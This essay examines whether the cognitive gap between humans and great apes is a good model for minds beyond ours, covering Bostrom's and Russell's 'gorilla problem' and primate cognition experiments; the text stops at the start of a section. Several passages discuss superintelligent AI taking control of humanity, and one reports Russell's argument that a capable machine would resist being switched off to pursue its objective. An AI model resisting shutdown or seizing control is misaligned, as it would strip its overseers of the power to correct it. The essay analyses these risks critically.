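# The cognitive gap between humans and other great apes as a model for minds beyond ours

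## The comparison with gorillas and chimpanzees, and the argument built on it

Humans decide what happens to gorillas and chimpanzees, and those animals cannot understand the human affairs that determine their fate, such as land prices, logging concessions and conservation law. Many writers infer that humans would be in the same position relative to a mind as far above them as they are above apes. They usually mean a future artificial intelligence (AI), but sometimes an extraterrestrial or an enhanced human.

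The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the comparison the form in which most people now meet it. Bostrom's argument, summarized on the Oxford Martin School's page for *Superintelligence* (2014), is that humans owe their dominant position to capabilities that the brains of other animals lack, and that the fate of the gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. If machine brains came to surpass human brains in general intelligence, the fate of humans would depend on the machines in the same way. Russell, who teaches at Berkeley and co-wrote the standard AI textbook,LINKS the comparison to what he calls the gorilla problem. *Human Compatible* (2019) defines this as the question of whether humans can keep "their supremacy and autonomy" in a world that includes machines with substantially greater intelligence. Russell supposes that gorillas, if they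 could comment, would take a very dim view of their situation, since their species has essentially no future beyond what humans allow.

Bostrom calls the more capable mind a superintelligence, which he defines as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. A chess program does not qualify, however well it plays, because it does only one thing. The definition leaves open what the mind runs on and whether it is conscious. It also gives no measure of "greatly", which is part of the appeal of the ape comparison. Readers can easily picture the gap between a chimpanzee and a human, and can use it in place of a measure.

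The term "great apes" here means chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans, although humans belong to the same biological family. The human line split from that of chimpanzees and bonobos roughly six or seven million years ago, from that of gorillas a few million years earlier, and from that of orangutans earlier still, so chimpanzees are more closely related to humans than to gorillas. The argument uses apes because they are such close relatives of humans. A fairly small biological difference accompanied an enormous difference in what humans and great apes can do to the world, which suggests that another fairly small difference might have as large an effect.

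In his version, Russell jokes that around ten million years ago the ancestors of the modern gorilla accidentally created the lineage that led to humans. Those animals were actually ancestors of both species, and neither species made the other. Humans, by contrast, would be making their superiors on purpose. Bostrom counts this as the one advantage humans have over the gorillas, because humans get to make the first move.

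### From Darwin to the gorilla problem

The argument's background assumption comes from Charles Darwin, who held in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that the difference in mind between humans and the higher animals, great as it is, is one of degree and not of kind. Darwin wanted to show that humans descend from animals, and was not predicting minds beyond ours. But if minds differ by degree, it is hard to see why the human mind should be the upper limit.

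Within a year the novelist Samuel Butler had extended the idea to machines that surpass humans. In *Erewhon* (1872) the opponents of machinery warn that humans will sink until they rank no higher in comparison with their machines "than the beasts of the field with ourselves". Butler's comparison is with animals in general instead of apes, and it concerns rank and power. Richard Thornton, the editor of a religious journal, had raised the worry about understanding in 1847, when he wrote that calculating machines might one day mend their own defects and then produce ideas "beyond the ken of mortal mind". Russell reprints both passages and suggests Thornton's may be the first speculation about existential risk from computing devices.

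Alan Turing knew Butler's book. In a 1951 lecture in Manchester, he said that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip "our feeble powers", and that at some stage people should expect them to take control. On BBC radio the same year, he added that even if humans kept the machines subservient by switching off the power at strategic moments, our species ought to feel greatly humbled. Turing did not use the comparison with apes, and in these passages he gave little argument for his prediction.

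In 1965, I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the first such machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. This matters to the ape comparison because a machine only slightly cleverer than a person would have a lead more like a clever person's over a dull one than a human's over a gorilla. Good offered a route from that slight lead to a wide gap. But Russell points out that each improvement might be harder to make than the last, in which case the process would slow down and eventually stop.

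The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge added a comparison with animals to Good's idea. In a 1993 paper for a NASA symposium, he wrote that Good's machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote of superminds whose affairs stand to human concerns as human affairs stand to those of bacteria. From the 2000s on, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, used apes more quantitatively. He drew a scale of minds from mouse to Einstein, and he treated the evolution of humans from apes as evidence about how much extra ability a modest improvement in a brain can produce.

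Bostrom followed with his gorilla comparison in 2014, and Russell (2017) named it the "gorilla problem" in a TED talk, *3 principles for creating safer AI*. He showed a picture of gorillas holding a meeting about whether creating humans had been a good idea, and concluding that it had been a terrible one. The phrase caught on, and Campanella (2024) opened a commentary on AI risk with "the so-called gorilla problem".

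The comparison is still widely used. In *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), an interview with *The Economist* published in July, Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and its AI developer xAI, thought it unlikely that humans would still be in control in ten years. Given a vast difference in intelligence, he said, it is hard to imagine "that the chimpanzees would be in charge". In an interview with the biographer Walter Isaacson that aired on October 20, he could not see humans staying in control if there were a million times more digital than biological intelligence, according to Semana's *Elon Musk propone cambiar las historias sobre inteligencia artificial* (2026). 凤凰网's *马斯克发出惊人预言* (2026) reported that he also drew some comfort from the chimpanzees in that interview, because people do not usually go into the forest to meddle with them and a superintelligence might have just as little interest in running human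 lives.

Yet in an earlier interview, Axios' *Elon Musk*, he drew the opposite lesson from the same animals. He said that when one species of primate became much smarter than the rest, it pushed all the others into a very small habitat. The two remarks are compatible, because people can clear a forest for timber or farmland without having any interest in the chimpanzees. But the comparison needs something added before it can support a prediction, since one speaker can use it both to reassure and to alarm.

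### Brock's objection

The writer Mike Brock made roughly this complaint in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* (September 2026). He argues that the gorilla comparison gives a listener only a picture of helplessness, without establishing which capacities would give a machine similar power over people. An argument would have to identify what the machine can accomplish and explain how those accomplishments turn into power over people who may oppose it. Brock hears podcast discussions move from "better at a task" to "generally smarter", and then to "able to pursue a future of its own choosing", so that one comparative adjective covers several separate claims.

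Brock also asks speakers to say what they mean by intelligence, and points out that the serious definitions differ. The AI researcher François Chollet defines it as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Bostrom, in a paper that predates his book, uses the word to mean roughly the capacity for instrumental reasoning, or skill at finding means to an end. A system could score high on one and low on the other, so an argument that relies on both definitions at once is flawed.

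As a criticism of the podcast version this seems right. It has less force against Russell, who does not treat the gorilla as a proof either. In the TED talk he moves straight from the gorillas to the question of what exactly the problem is. In the book he grants that if a queasy feeling and a logical possibility were all anyone had to go on, the only plausible response would be to try to curtail AI research. The mechanism he then offers has no apes in it. People give a machine a fixed objective, they specify it badly, and a sufficiently capable machine will resist being switched off because it cannot achieve the objective once it is off. His example is a robot sent to fetch coffee, and it needs no fear of death to behave this way. (Brock is right that resistance to interruption would not prove such a fear. Russell's argument does not require one.)

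So the gorilla comparison illustrates what is at stake, but the causal claim needs a different argument. Anyone who relies on the comparison alone still has to meet Brock's demand.

### The argument in premises

People who argue about AI in public often leave part of their reasoning unstated. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models together to extract 1,943 conclusions, and the reasoning behind each, from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. For 76% of the conclusions, the speaker left at least one premise implicit. Speakers left out about 9% of their factual claims, about a third of their causal claims and 40% of their definitions. Optimists and pessimists about existential risk disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts, and rarely about present facts.

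The ape comparison fits this pattern closely. Its factual part, that gorillas depend on human decisions, is vivid and nobody disputes it. The causal and definitional parts mostly go unspoken. Written out in full, the argument needs five premises:

1. Humans far exceed the great apes in cognitive ability.
2. This difference explains both the power of humans over apes and the apes' failure to understand humans.
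3. Minds can be ordered well enough for "far above humans" to have a meaning.
4. Minds that far above humans are possible.
5. A gap of that size above humans would have the same effects again.

People conclude from these premises that humans could not understand any such mind and could not secure their own future beside it. Both conclusions apply only if such a mind exists, and the premises don't imply that anyone will build a superintelligence, let alone when.

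Premise 1 has to be tested by experiment, especially its use of the word "far". A person with schooling, language and a laptop is obviously far ahead of a chimpanzee, but it is much less obvious how far ahead a person would be without them.

That doubt also applies to premise 2, which is a causal claim with a serious rival. The difference may have come from individual brainpower or from cumulative culture, meaning knowledge and technique built up over generations until no individual could have invented them alone. Bostrom's own account draws on both. He describes the human advantage in general intelligence as modest and says that it compounded as each generation built on the achievements of its predecessors. If the compounding accounts for most of the difference, then it is a mistake to compare one machine brain with one human brain.

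Short versions of the argument leave out premise 3. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) states the argument in three steps: intelligence gives humans power over the world and over other species, humans will build systems with superhuman intelligence, and so humans face the problem of keeping power, forever, over entities more powerful than themselves. "Superhuman intelligence" presupposes some kind of ordering. In the same essay, Russell calls a single scale of intelligence completely inapplicable to AI, because a search engine remembers very well but cannot plan, while a chess program plans very well but cannot remember. These claims are consistent because premise 3 requires much less than a single scale. It would be enough, for instance, if one mind were at least as good as another at every ability considered and better at some.

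Premise 4 depends on the size of the gap. Russell asks what evidence there could be that no physically possible arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain, and it is hard to think of any. But that shows only that something better than a human brain is possible. The argument depends on the stronger claim that something could be better by about the margin that separates humans from apes, and that claim needs its own support.

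Premise 5 introduces the analogy itself. Someone could accept the first four premises and still hold that the human case is special, because humans, unlike gorillas, have language, writing and science, and can ask the other mind questions or study how it works. If these abilities mark a threshold that a mind crosses only once, the gap between humans and a mind beyond ours might be quite unlike the gap between gorillas and humans.

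### What an analogy can establish

In an argument by analogy, someone observes that a less familiar case matches a familiar one in some respects and infers that it also shares a further feature of the familiar one. The philosopher of science Mary Hesse distinguished the likenesses between the cases from the causal relations within each case, and such an argument relies on both. In the ape comparison, the likeness is a large gap in cognitive ability, and the causal relation is that this gap gives the more able side power and leaves the other baffled. Any two things are alike in countless ways, so the strength of an analogy comes almost entirely from how well people understand the causal relation.

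The most common complaint about the ape comparison is that it rests on a single observed case, and this is true. As far as anyone knows, only one species has become so much more capable than all the others that it decides what happens to them. Human dominance over gorillas, chimpanzees, whales and thousands of other species counts as one case because the dominant species is the same each time, so whatever was peculiar to humans is present in every example.

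The estimate depends heavily on how the cases are counted. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that the next trial succeeds as (s + 1)/(n + 2), after s successes in n trials, for someone who began with no view about the underlying rate. The rule gives 1/2 before any trial and 2/3 after one success in one trial. Someone who counted twenty subordinate species as twenty separate successful trials would get 21/22, or about 95%. The justified estimate is much closer to 2/3 than to 95%, and it depends more on the starting assumption than on the evidence from apes.

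Still, one case can be enough when people understand the mechanism. Physicists tested the plutonium implosion bomb once, in July 1945, and had good reason to expect the second one to explode too, because they knew why the first one had. The ape comparison is weak as it stands more because premise 2 is still disputed, with no agreed account of why humans ended up in charge, than because it rests on a single case.

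Other primates offer a partial test of the argument. Chimpanzees do better than baboons on many laboratory problems, and they hunt monkeys, yet baboons occupy far more of Africa. Being somewhat cleverer has not given chimpanzees any control over the future of baboons. A defender can reply that the gap is too small, or that chimpanzees never reached some threshold such as language or cumulative technology. Both replies are reasonable, but a defender who gives the second concedes that humans gained their power over other apes through something more specific than extra intelligence. Premise 5 then requires another such threshold above humans.

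The comparison alone can refute some blanket reassurances. Gorillas are stronger than humans and were living in their forests first, but neither fact protects them. They are a counterexample to the claims that intelligence confers no power and that a species cannot lose its standing to a more intelligent newcomer. This puts the burden of argument on people who think the matter too silly to discuss. The comparison does not show how likely humans are to lose their own standing, or which animal they would then resemble, since dogs, rats and dairy cows also live under human power, on very different terms.

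The conclusions about understanding and control also need separate treatment, because neither implies the other. A chess player can follow every move of a lost game afterwards and still have had no way to win it, so understanding does not guarantee control. Control is also possible without understanding. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading algorithms helped wipe out about $1 trillion on the New York Stock Exchange within minutes. A halt in trading stopped the fall, although Russell notes that what happened is still not well understood. In practice, understanding a system helps in controlling it, so evidence that we would lack one is some evidence that we would lack the other. But an objection that defeats one conclusion may not defeat the other.

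Russell's own research depends on the difference between failing to understand machines and losing control to them. He proposes machines that are uncertain about what people want, treat human behaviour as evidence about it, and therefore have a reason to let people switch them off. Russell thinks this design could make AI systems "of arbitrary intelligence" provably beneficial, which would include systems whose reasoning no human could follow. If he is right, people could understand such systems as little as gorillas understand humans and still keep their autonomy.

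## What experiments show about the gap between humans and other great apes

The argument's first premise is that humans far exceed the great apes in cognitive ability. Psychologists can test this by giving people and apes the same problems, but for a long time each study used a different task and only a few animals, so the results could not be combined. To address this, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave a battery of 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. Each participant completed every task, which took three to five hours in total, spread over several days. The children had been talking for about a year and were several years from starting school, so reading and arithmetic could not help them.

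Ten of the tasks concerned objects. In the noise task, an experimenter shook two cups, and the participant could tell from the rattle which one held the reward. In the transposition task, the experimenter hid a reward under one of three cups and then swapped the cups in full view. The other six tasks concerned people. In the social learning task, an experimenter demonstrated the solution to a simple but not obvious problem, and the participant then tried to solve it.

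On the physical tasks the children and the chimpanzees came out level, at about 68% correct, with the orangutans at 59%. On the social tasks the children reached 74% and both ape species about half that. Some of the individual tasks look quite different from the averages:

| Share of correct answers | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical tasks overall** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
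| Noise | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| Transposition | 57% | 70% | 47% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| **Social tasks overall** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Social learning | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Following someone's gaze | 45% | 22% | 17% |
| Pointing to the cup with the reward | 72% | 74% | 73% |

Each headline result depends heavily on one task. The social score is an average of three scales, one of which consists only of the social learning task, with three trials. Without that scale, the children's lead over the chimpanzees shrinks from 38 percentage points to 20. The parity on physical tasks depends a lot on the stick task, which each participant tried once. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average and had probably handled far more sticks than any two-year-old. Without that trial, the children outscore the chimpanzees 80% to 63% on the remaining tasks about causes, and by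 about five points on the physical tasks as a whole.

The raw percentages in the noise task also understate the difference between children and chimpanzees, because a participant who guesses still picks the right cup half the time. Suppose a participant knows the answer on a share p of the trials and guesses on the rest. The expected score is then p + (1 − p)/2, so the chimpanzees' 61% corresponds to p = 0.22 and the children's 85% to p = 0.70. On this simple model, the children understood the rattle about three times as often as the chimpanzees.

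Herrmann and colleagues concluded that young children are ahead of apes in specialised social skills but not in general intelligence. They also allowed that children may be better at grasping hidden causes of any sort, including other people's thoughts. The noise results fit this second explanation rather well.

### Objections to the battery

Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, list this study among nine comparisons of apes and humans that, in their view, failed to separate the effects of species from those of upbringing and test conditions. The children were 2 years old, while the apes were 3 to 21. The children had also spent their whole lives with people who point at things, hand them over and look at what they are talking about. Most captive apes have not, and the social tasks rely on these habits.

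Their best evidence comes from comparisons that remove one of the differences. In an earlier study of pointing, eight apes did worse overall than young children at using a human's gesture to find food. But two of the eight, the orangutan Chantek and the chimpanzee Erika, had grown up in human cultural surroundings and performed about as well as the children. In another study, about half of the infants pointed at a distant toy without moving closer, while all ten apes went up to the food before gesturing. But the toys were less than two metres away, and the food was six metres away. When Leavens and colleagues placed food at roughly the infants' distance from 166 chimpanzees, half signalled from where they were.

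Chantek and Erika are only two animals, and Herrmann and colleagues had anticipated part of the criticism. They reported that in earlier work with the same social tasks, apes did no better with a partner of their own species than with a human. The children were shyer than the apes, and shyness did not predict social scores in any of the species. The complaint about testing apes through cage mesh applies only partly to this study, because the children and some of the apes sat behind the same kind of Plexiglas window. Still, nobody has shown that upbringing contributes nothing to the social gap, and the evidence from these two apes suggests it contributes something.

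The primatologist Christophe Boesch objected more broadly, in *What Makes Us Human (Homo sapiens)?*, that most claims about uniquely human abilities compare captive chimpanzees with white, middle-class Westerners, and that neither group represents its species. For example, Western children usually understand by the age of four that another person can hold a false belief. Children in some other populations reach this point much later, and in a few populations researchers did not observe it even in the older children they tested. A reply to Boesch, *Assessing the Validity of Ape-Human Comparisons* (2008), argues that such experiments are difficult but valid when researchers are careful enough about method. For premise 1, it is more useful to ask how far an ape can develop with the best possible upbringing. The language projects described below come closest to answering that question.

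A different weakness emerged when Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the same battery to 13 long-tailed macaques and 5 olive baboons. Chimpanzees outperform baboons on many other laboratory problems, but here they did better only on the tasks about causes, mainly because no monkey managed to use the stick. The macaques outscored both ape species on "theory of mind", the scale meant to measure understanding of what others see and want, although much of their lead came from following a person's gaze, which may be little more than a reflex.

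Monkeys may really be about as clever as apes. Schmitt and colleagues also raise the possibility that the social tasks are so hard for all these animals that their scores bunch near the bottom, and the physical tasks so easy that they bunch near the top. Results from birds make it look likely that the social tasks are too hard. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* describes 37 parrots of four species that often performed at chance on the battery but did about as well as chimpanzees on its social tasks. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that ravens also did about as well as apes on a battery of this kind. If a parrot that is mostly guessing can match a chimpanzee, the social tasks show that children are ahead but are a poor measure of how far.

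### Where apes match people or beat them

The chimpanzees' lead on transposition was consistent with an earlier result. *Tracking the displacement of objects* (Barth and Call, 2006) found that apes and children were about equally good at most ways of following a hidden object, but that apes were better when the containers changed places.

The best-known ape success belongs to Ayumu, a young chimpanzee at Kyoto University's Primate Research Institute in Inuyama. Inoue and Matsuzawa, in *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees*, taught three mothers and their young to touch the numerals 1 to 9 in ascending order on a screen. Ayumu's mother, Ai, had known numerals for years. In a harder version, five numerals appeared in random places before white squares covered them, and the player had to touch the squares in the right order. Someone touching at random would succeed once in 120 trials on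 average. The shortest display lasted 210 milliseconds, too short for the eyes to move around the screen.

Nine university students did worse as the display time got shorter, and Ai did worse than the students' average. Ayumu's accuracy hardly changed. At 210 milliseconds, he answered correctly about 79% of the time, far more often than any of the students.

Ayumu, however, had practised the task, unlike the students. Silberberg and Kearns (2009), in *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, let two people practise, and they became as accurate as Ayumu. Two practised university students have since beaten him by a wide margin. The experiment is therefore not good evidence that chimpanzees have better memories than humans, although Ayumu's ability to take in five numerals and their positions at a glance is still impressive. This rebuttal relies on the principle that a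 fair comparison requires equal preparation, which Leavens and colleagues apply to pointing. Anyone who accepts that principle here should also accept it when it narrows the human lead.

Estimates of chimpanzee memory vary considerably. Read, Manrique and Walker (2021), in *On the working memory of humans and great apes*, reviewed experiments on working memory, the information a mind can hold and use at one time. They put the capacity of chimpanzees at 2 ± 1 items, about the level of a child of four or five, and that of adult humans at 7 ± 2. The chimpanzee figure was first inferred from how chimpanzees crack nuts, and the human figure includes the benefit of memory strategies. Another common estimate for humans, about four items, covers only what a person can keep in the focus of attention.

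Christoph Völter, quoted in Seed Lab's *New study on chimpanzee working memory*, puts chimpanzees' working memory closer to that of seven-year-olds. In the experiment, 13 zoo chimpanzees searched containers for food and had to remember which ones they had already tried, with a 15-second wait between choices. Some remembered at least their last four choices. They may have done so well because the task needed little training. The disagreement between estimates is a reason not to quote any single number for the size of the gap.

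Chimpanzees have also done better than people in simple competitive games. In *Chimpanzee choice rates in competitive games match equilibrium game theory predictions* (Martin, Bhui and colleagues, 2014), two players each chose left or right. One player won when the choices matched and the other when they differed, so a predictable player would lose to an attentive opponent. According to Caltech, where part of the team worked, the experiments compared six chimpanzees with 16 Japanese students.

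Game theory gives an exact standard for this kind of play, the Nash equilibrium, at which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Suppose the player who wants a match earns three pieces of apple for matching on the left and one for matching on the right. The opponent should then choose left with the probability q that gives the matcher the same average reward on either side, so 3q = 1 − q and q = 1/4. Because the opponent's best mixture depends on the matcher's rewards, a player who simply favours the side where its own rewards are larger will not play the equilibrium strategy.

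The chimpanzees' choices came extremely close to the equilibrium and shifted with it when the rewards changed. The chimpanzees were closer to it than two groups of human players were, and they responded more to earlier rounds. Martin and colleagues therefore found a real but narrow case of apes outplaying people. Equilibrium play protects a player from exploitation, but a different strategy would win more against a careless opponent. Players can also move towards the equilibrium by trial and error over many rounds, without reasoning about the opponent, and we would expect animals that learn this way to respond strongly to recent rounds.

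### Language, order and abstract relations

The human lead is widest in language. Around 1950 a couple in Florida raised a chimpanzee named Viki at home and, after years of effort, got her to voice about four words. Researchers then switched to hand signs, since apes have poor control of their voices. Washoe, the first chimpanzee to learn signs from American Sign Language, learned more than a hundred. The psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped to go further with a chimpanzee called Nim, but after studying the videotapes he reported in 1979 that Nim mostly echoed his teachers. Nim's longer strings of signs, he found, added repetition and very little meaning. Critics blamed the teaching, because Nim had a long succession of teachers and many of his lessons were drills.

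Kanzi, a bonobo, picked up his first symbols as an infant while researchers were trying to teach them to his adoptive mother. In 1993 Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and colleagues reported how he responded to 660 spoken requests in English, many of them deliberately odd so that he could not guess them from the situation. Kanzi, who was eight when tested, carried out 72% correctly, compared with 66% for a two-year-old girl. The linguist Robert Truswell later looked at the requests that named two objects to fetch. Kanzi got only about a fifth of those right, while the girl got about two thirds. He seems to have understood the words and worked out a likely action, with much less grasp of how words combine into phrases.

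Kanzi's result is the best evidence of apes' abilities, but it also shows how far they are behind humans. He kept up with a two-year-old, which few linguists had expected. But a child stays at that level for only a few months, and Kanzi, who died in 2025 at 44, never moved far beyond it. He mostly used one symbol at a time, usually to ask for something.

Ross (2018), in *Two fallacies in comparisons between humans and non-humans*, warns against inferring too much from this. Language-taught apes use their symbols to express desires and do not tell stories or defend opinions, but they may see no value in doing so. By the same reasoning, dogs could judge humans stupid because we keep no record of our neighbours' scents. Ross is right that people often confuse a lack of interest with a lack of ability. But a lack of interest explains less well why Kanzi had trouble with requests for two objects,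 since he was trying to do as people asked and frequently failed.

People remember the order of events much better than the other animals tested, even when the animals receive food for correct answers. In 2017, Stefano Ghirlanda, Johan Lind and Magnus Enquist collected 108 experiments on 14 species of birds and mammals. Animals regularly confused a red light followed by a green one with green followed by red, sometimes after thousands of trials, whereas people learn such tasks almost perfectly within tens of trials. In 2023, Lind and colleagues ran the first direct test with great apes. Even after more than 2,000 trials, bonobos failed to learn to distinguish two stimuli from the same two in reverse order. Human participants solved the problem almost at once.

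Ayumu's performance need not contradict this, because his numerals all appeared together and he had learned the order 1 to 9 through long training. The bonobos had to remember which of two things came first. Someone who cannot reliably do that would struggle to follow a sentence or a recipe, so this could plausibly be a deep difference between humans and other apes. However, the evidence from apes comes from very few animals, and repeating the experiment with chimpanzees would be worthwhile.

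Apes' grasp of abstract relations is harder to judge. In the standard test, the participant sees a pair of identical shapes and must choose another identical pair over a pair of unlike shapes. Neither choice contains a shape from the first pair, so the correct choice matches it in the relation "same", not in shape. Roger Thompson and colleagues reported in 1997 that three chimpanzees previously trained with plastic tokens or numerals passed, and that they did as well as Sarah, a chimpanzee with years of language training. Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli objected in 2008 that an animal could pass by noticing how much variety a display contains, without understanding relations between relations.

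Chimpanzees have trouble with some other relations that people hardly notice. A child who learns to pick red when shown the sign for "red" will readily pick the sign when shown red. *Symbolic representation of number in chimpanzees* (2009), a review of the research project that included Ayumu, lists this symmetry of symbols, along with imitation and matching across the senses, among the things chimpanzees do worse than humans.

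### Findings from 2025 and 2026

Three recent discoveries concern abilities that many scholars had thought only humans have. In 2025 Hanna Schleihauf and colleagues published experiments in *Science* on whether chimpanzees revise their beliefs when the evidence changes. *Chimps can do something that AI can't* (Flam, 2025) describes how chimpanzees at the Ngamba Island sanctuary in Uganda, where some of the animals in the 2007 battery had lived, chose between two canisters that might contain food. The researchers let them see food through a window in one canister, for instance, or hear something rattle in the other. They then added, removed or altered the evidence and let the chimpanzees choose again. Between 15 and 23 chimpanzees took part in each of the five experiments.

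In the most interesting condition, what had looked like fruit turned out to be a picture of fruit, and the chimpanzees discounted it and went back to a weaker clue they remembered. An animal that followed only the most recent or most vivid cue would not do this. Brian Hare, who helped run the 2007 battery, told Flam that this was the strongest evidence yet that "we share the planet with another rational being". The psychologist Alison Gopnik saw it as a sign that the chimpanzees could evaluate what they know and do not know. These are strong conclusions to draw from choices between two canisters, but the experiments do undermine the old idea that only humans weigh reasons.

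Also in 2025, Mélissa Berthet, Martin Surbeck and Simon Townsend reported how wild bonobos in the Congo combine their calls. They recorded the circumstances of 700 vocalisations in detail and used these to estimate what each call and combination means. In three of the four meaningful combinations they found, one call changes the meaning of the other instead of just adding to it. Similarly, "heavy" in "heavy smoker" describes how much a person smokes rather than their weight. Linguists had found no good evidence of this in animals before. However, bonobos have a small stock of calls, and nobody has found them combining these into anything like an open-ended sentence.

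The third discovery was about Kanzi and was published in 2026, after his death. Amalia Bastos and Christopher Krupenye pretended to pour juice from an empty jug into two empty cups, then pretended to empty one of them. When they asked Kanzi where the juice was, he pointed to the cup that should still have held some on about two thirds of the trials. Guessing would have given half. He usually chose real juice over pretend juice when offered both, so he was not just confused about what was there. But Kanzi was one animal with a unique upbringing, and a child playing tea party can do much better than two thirds.

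These findings make it harder to claim that apes entirely lack reason, imagination or the ability to combine signals, but they change estimates of the gap's size much less. A bonobo that joins two calls has something in common with a person who writes a novel, but the difference between their abilities is still enormous.

### The gap at two and the gap at twenty

The 2007 battery tested the children at only one age. *Differences in the Early Cognitive Development of Children and Great Apes* (Wobber, 2014) covers earlier and later ages, comparing 48 children aged two to four with 26 chimpanzees and 23 bonobos of about the same ages. On the physical tasks, the children did no better than the apes at two, but they were ahead at three and much further ahead at four. The apes' scores did not rise significantly over those years. On the social tasks, the children were already ahead at two, and their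 lead grew with age.

The experimenters set a minimum score on each of the 14 tasks to mark when a species had acquired the skill. The average child had reached that score on nine tasks by age two and on all 14 by age four, while the apes had reached it on four tasks by age two and eight by age four. The researchers followed a group of 44 young apes for three years. These apes reached the minimum score for choosing and using tools only at about age seven, and by age eight, the oldest in the sample, they still had not reached it for copying a demonstrated action.

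Matching the ages addresses one of the complaints made by Leavens and colleagues, but not the one about upbringing, since these children too came from Leipzig families and most of the apes were sanctuary orphans. Wobber found that orphans did as well as mother-reared apes on social tasks but somewhat worse on physical ones. Children and apes did not differ on three extra tasks that measured attention and motivation, so boredom is unlikely to explain the results.

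The near parity found in 2007 therefore looks temporary. Children of two and a half scored about the same on physical tasks as chimpanzees with an average age of ten, and were just about to overtake them. Human adults would presumably get nearly everything right, so the battery couldn't measure how far ahead they are. To judge that, we have to look at what adults do outside the laboratory. People write contracts and build hospitals, and no other ape has done anything comparable.

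Premise 1 is true, then, if it concerns what adult humans and adult apes can achieve. It doesn't hold for every ability, since chimpanzees can follow shuffled cups better than small children and play some games closer to the theoretical ideal than university students do. In language and in memory for order, the human lead is so large that the two species can barely be scored on the same scale. But the adults we compare with apes have had decades of instruction from other people, and even the students who lost to Ayumu had learned their numerals from someone else. These experiments can't show how much of the lead humans would have without that help.

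## Whether brains or accumulated culture made the difference

According to Premise 2, a difference in cognitive ability explains why humans have power over apes and why apes fail to understand humans. The main rival explanation is cumulative culture, which is harder to measure than the brain.

### Brains, neurons and genomes

A human brain has a volume of about 1,350 cubic centimetres, compared with roughly 400 for a chimpanzee and 500 for a gorilla. Researchers have often compared an animal's brain with the size expected for its body, which makes humans look even more exceptional. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel points out in *The Human Brain in Numbers* (2009) that this measure ranks capuchin monkeys far above gorillas, although gorillas do better on cognitive tests.

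She counts neurons instead, using a method she developed with Roberto Lent. It turns brain tissue into a soup of cell nuclei, so the total for a whole brain can be estimated from a few samples. Her chapter in *In the Light of Evolution* (2013) reports that a tenfold increase in neurons makes a rodent brain about 35 times heavier, but a primate brain only 10 or 11 times heavier. A rodent brain that weighed as much as a human one would have about 12 billion neurons. The human brain has around 86 billion, as expected for a primate brain of its size, so she calls it a scaled-up primate brain. The same scaling predicts 28 billion neurons for a chimpanzee and 33 billion for a gorilla.

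The estimate that the human brain has 86 billion neurons comes from the brains of four men. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculated the uncertainty in that estimate. The four brains averaged 86.1 billion neurons with a standard deviation of 8.1 billion, which gives a 95% margin of error of about 13 billion either way (3.182 × 8.1/√4). In the only other study Goriely found, by Lent's group, the brains of five elderly women averaged 67 billion. Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defends the 86 billion figure.

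This dispute matters little to the ape comparison. Goriely's lowest plausible average, 61 billion neurons, is more than twice the chimpanzee figure, and the highest, 99 billion, is three and a half times as large. A more serious weakness is that the ape figures are predictions from the scaling rule, since nobody had counted the neurons in a whole chimpanzee or gorilla brain.

The cerebral cortex, the outer part of the brain, does much of the planning and reasoning. *The elephant brain in numbers* estimates that it has 8 billion neurons in chimpanzees and 9 billion in gorillas and orangutans. *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* reports that the human cortex has roughly twice as many neurons as that of other great apes, with the same layers and proportions of cell types. "Twice" is a loose figure, though, because the three human studies compared in *The uniqueness of the human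 brain* found averages of about 10, 16.5 and 21 billion.

More neurons do not reliably mean more intelligence, either. Herculano-Houzel predicted in 2013 that humans would have more neurons than any other animal. An African elephant turned out to have about three times as many as a human, although nearly all were in the cerebellum and only 5.6 billion were in the cortex. Long-finned pilot whales seem to have about 37 billion neurons in the cortex, more than any of the human averages. Even among primates, the evidence that neuron counts explain cognitive performance "remains ambiguous", according to *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* (2025).

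The familiar claim that humans and chimpanzees share 98 or 99% of their DNA needs a qualification too. The figure comes from lining up matching stretches of the two genomes and counting the single letters that differ, which came to about 1.2% in the first draft of the chimpanzee genome in 2005. That count leaves out stretches without a clear match. In *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*, Yoo, Rhie and colleagues (2025) read the genomes of six ape species almost from end to end, so they could finally examine those stretches. Depending on the comparison, between 12.5% and 27.3% of an ape genome did not line up one-to-one.

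The old percentage is still right for the parts of the human and chimpanzee genomes that can be aligned. The range does not show that the two species are only 80% alike, because it covers comparisons among all the apes, including the siamang, a gibbon. Much of the mismatch is repetitive DNA that changes quickly or is hard for software to align.

Neither percentage measures a mental difference. Researchers have linked several genes, including *SRGAP2C* and *NOTCH2NL*, to the evolution of the human frontal cortex. These genes arose when stretches of DNA duplicated, and older comparisons handled duplicated stretches worst. A few such changes could affect a brain more than millions of altered DNA letters elsewhere.

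### A new ability or more of the same

Humans have two or three times as much brain tissue as other great apes, and the tissue is broadly the same. Psychologists disagree about whether the increase gave humans a new kind of ability or just more of what other apes already had.

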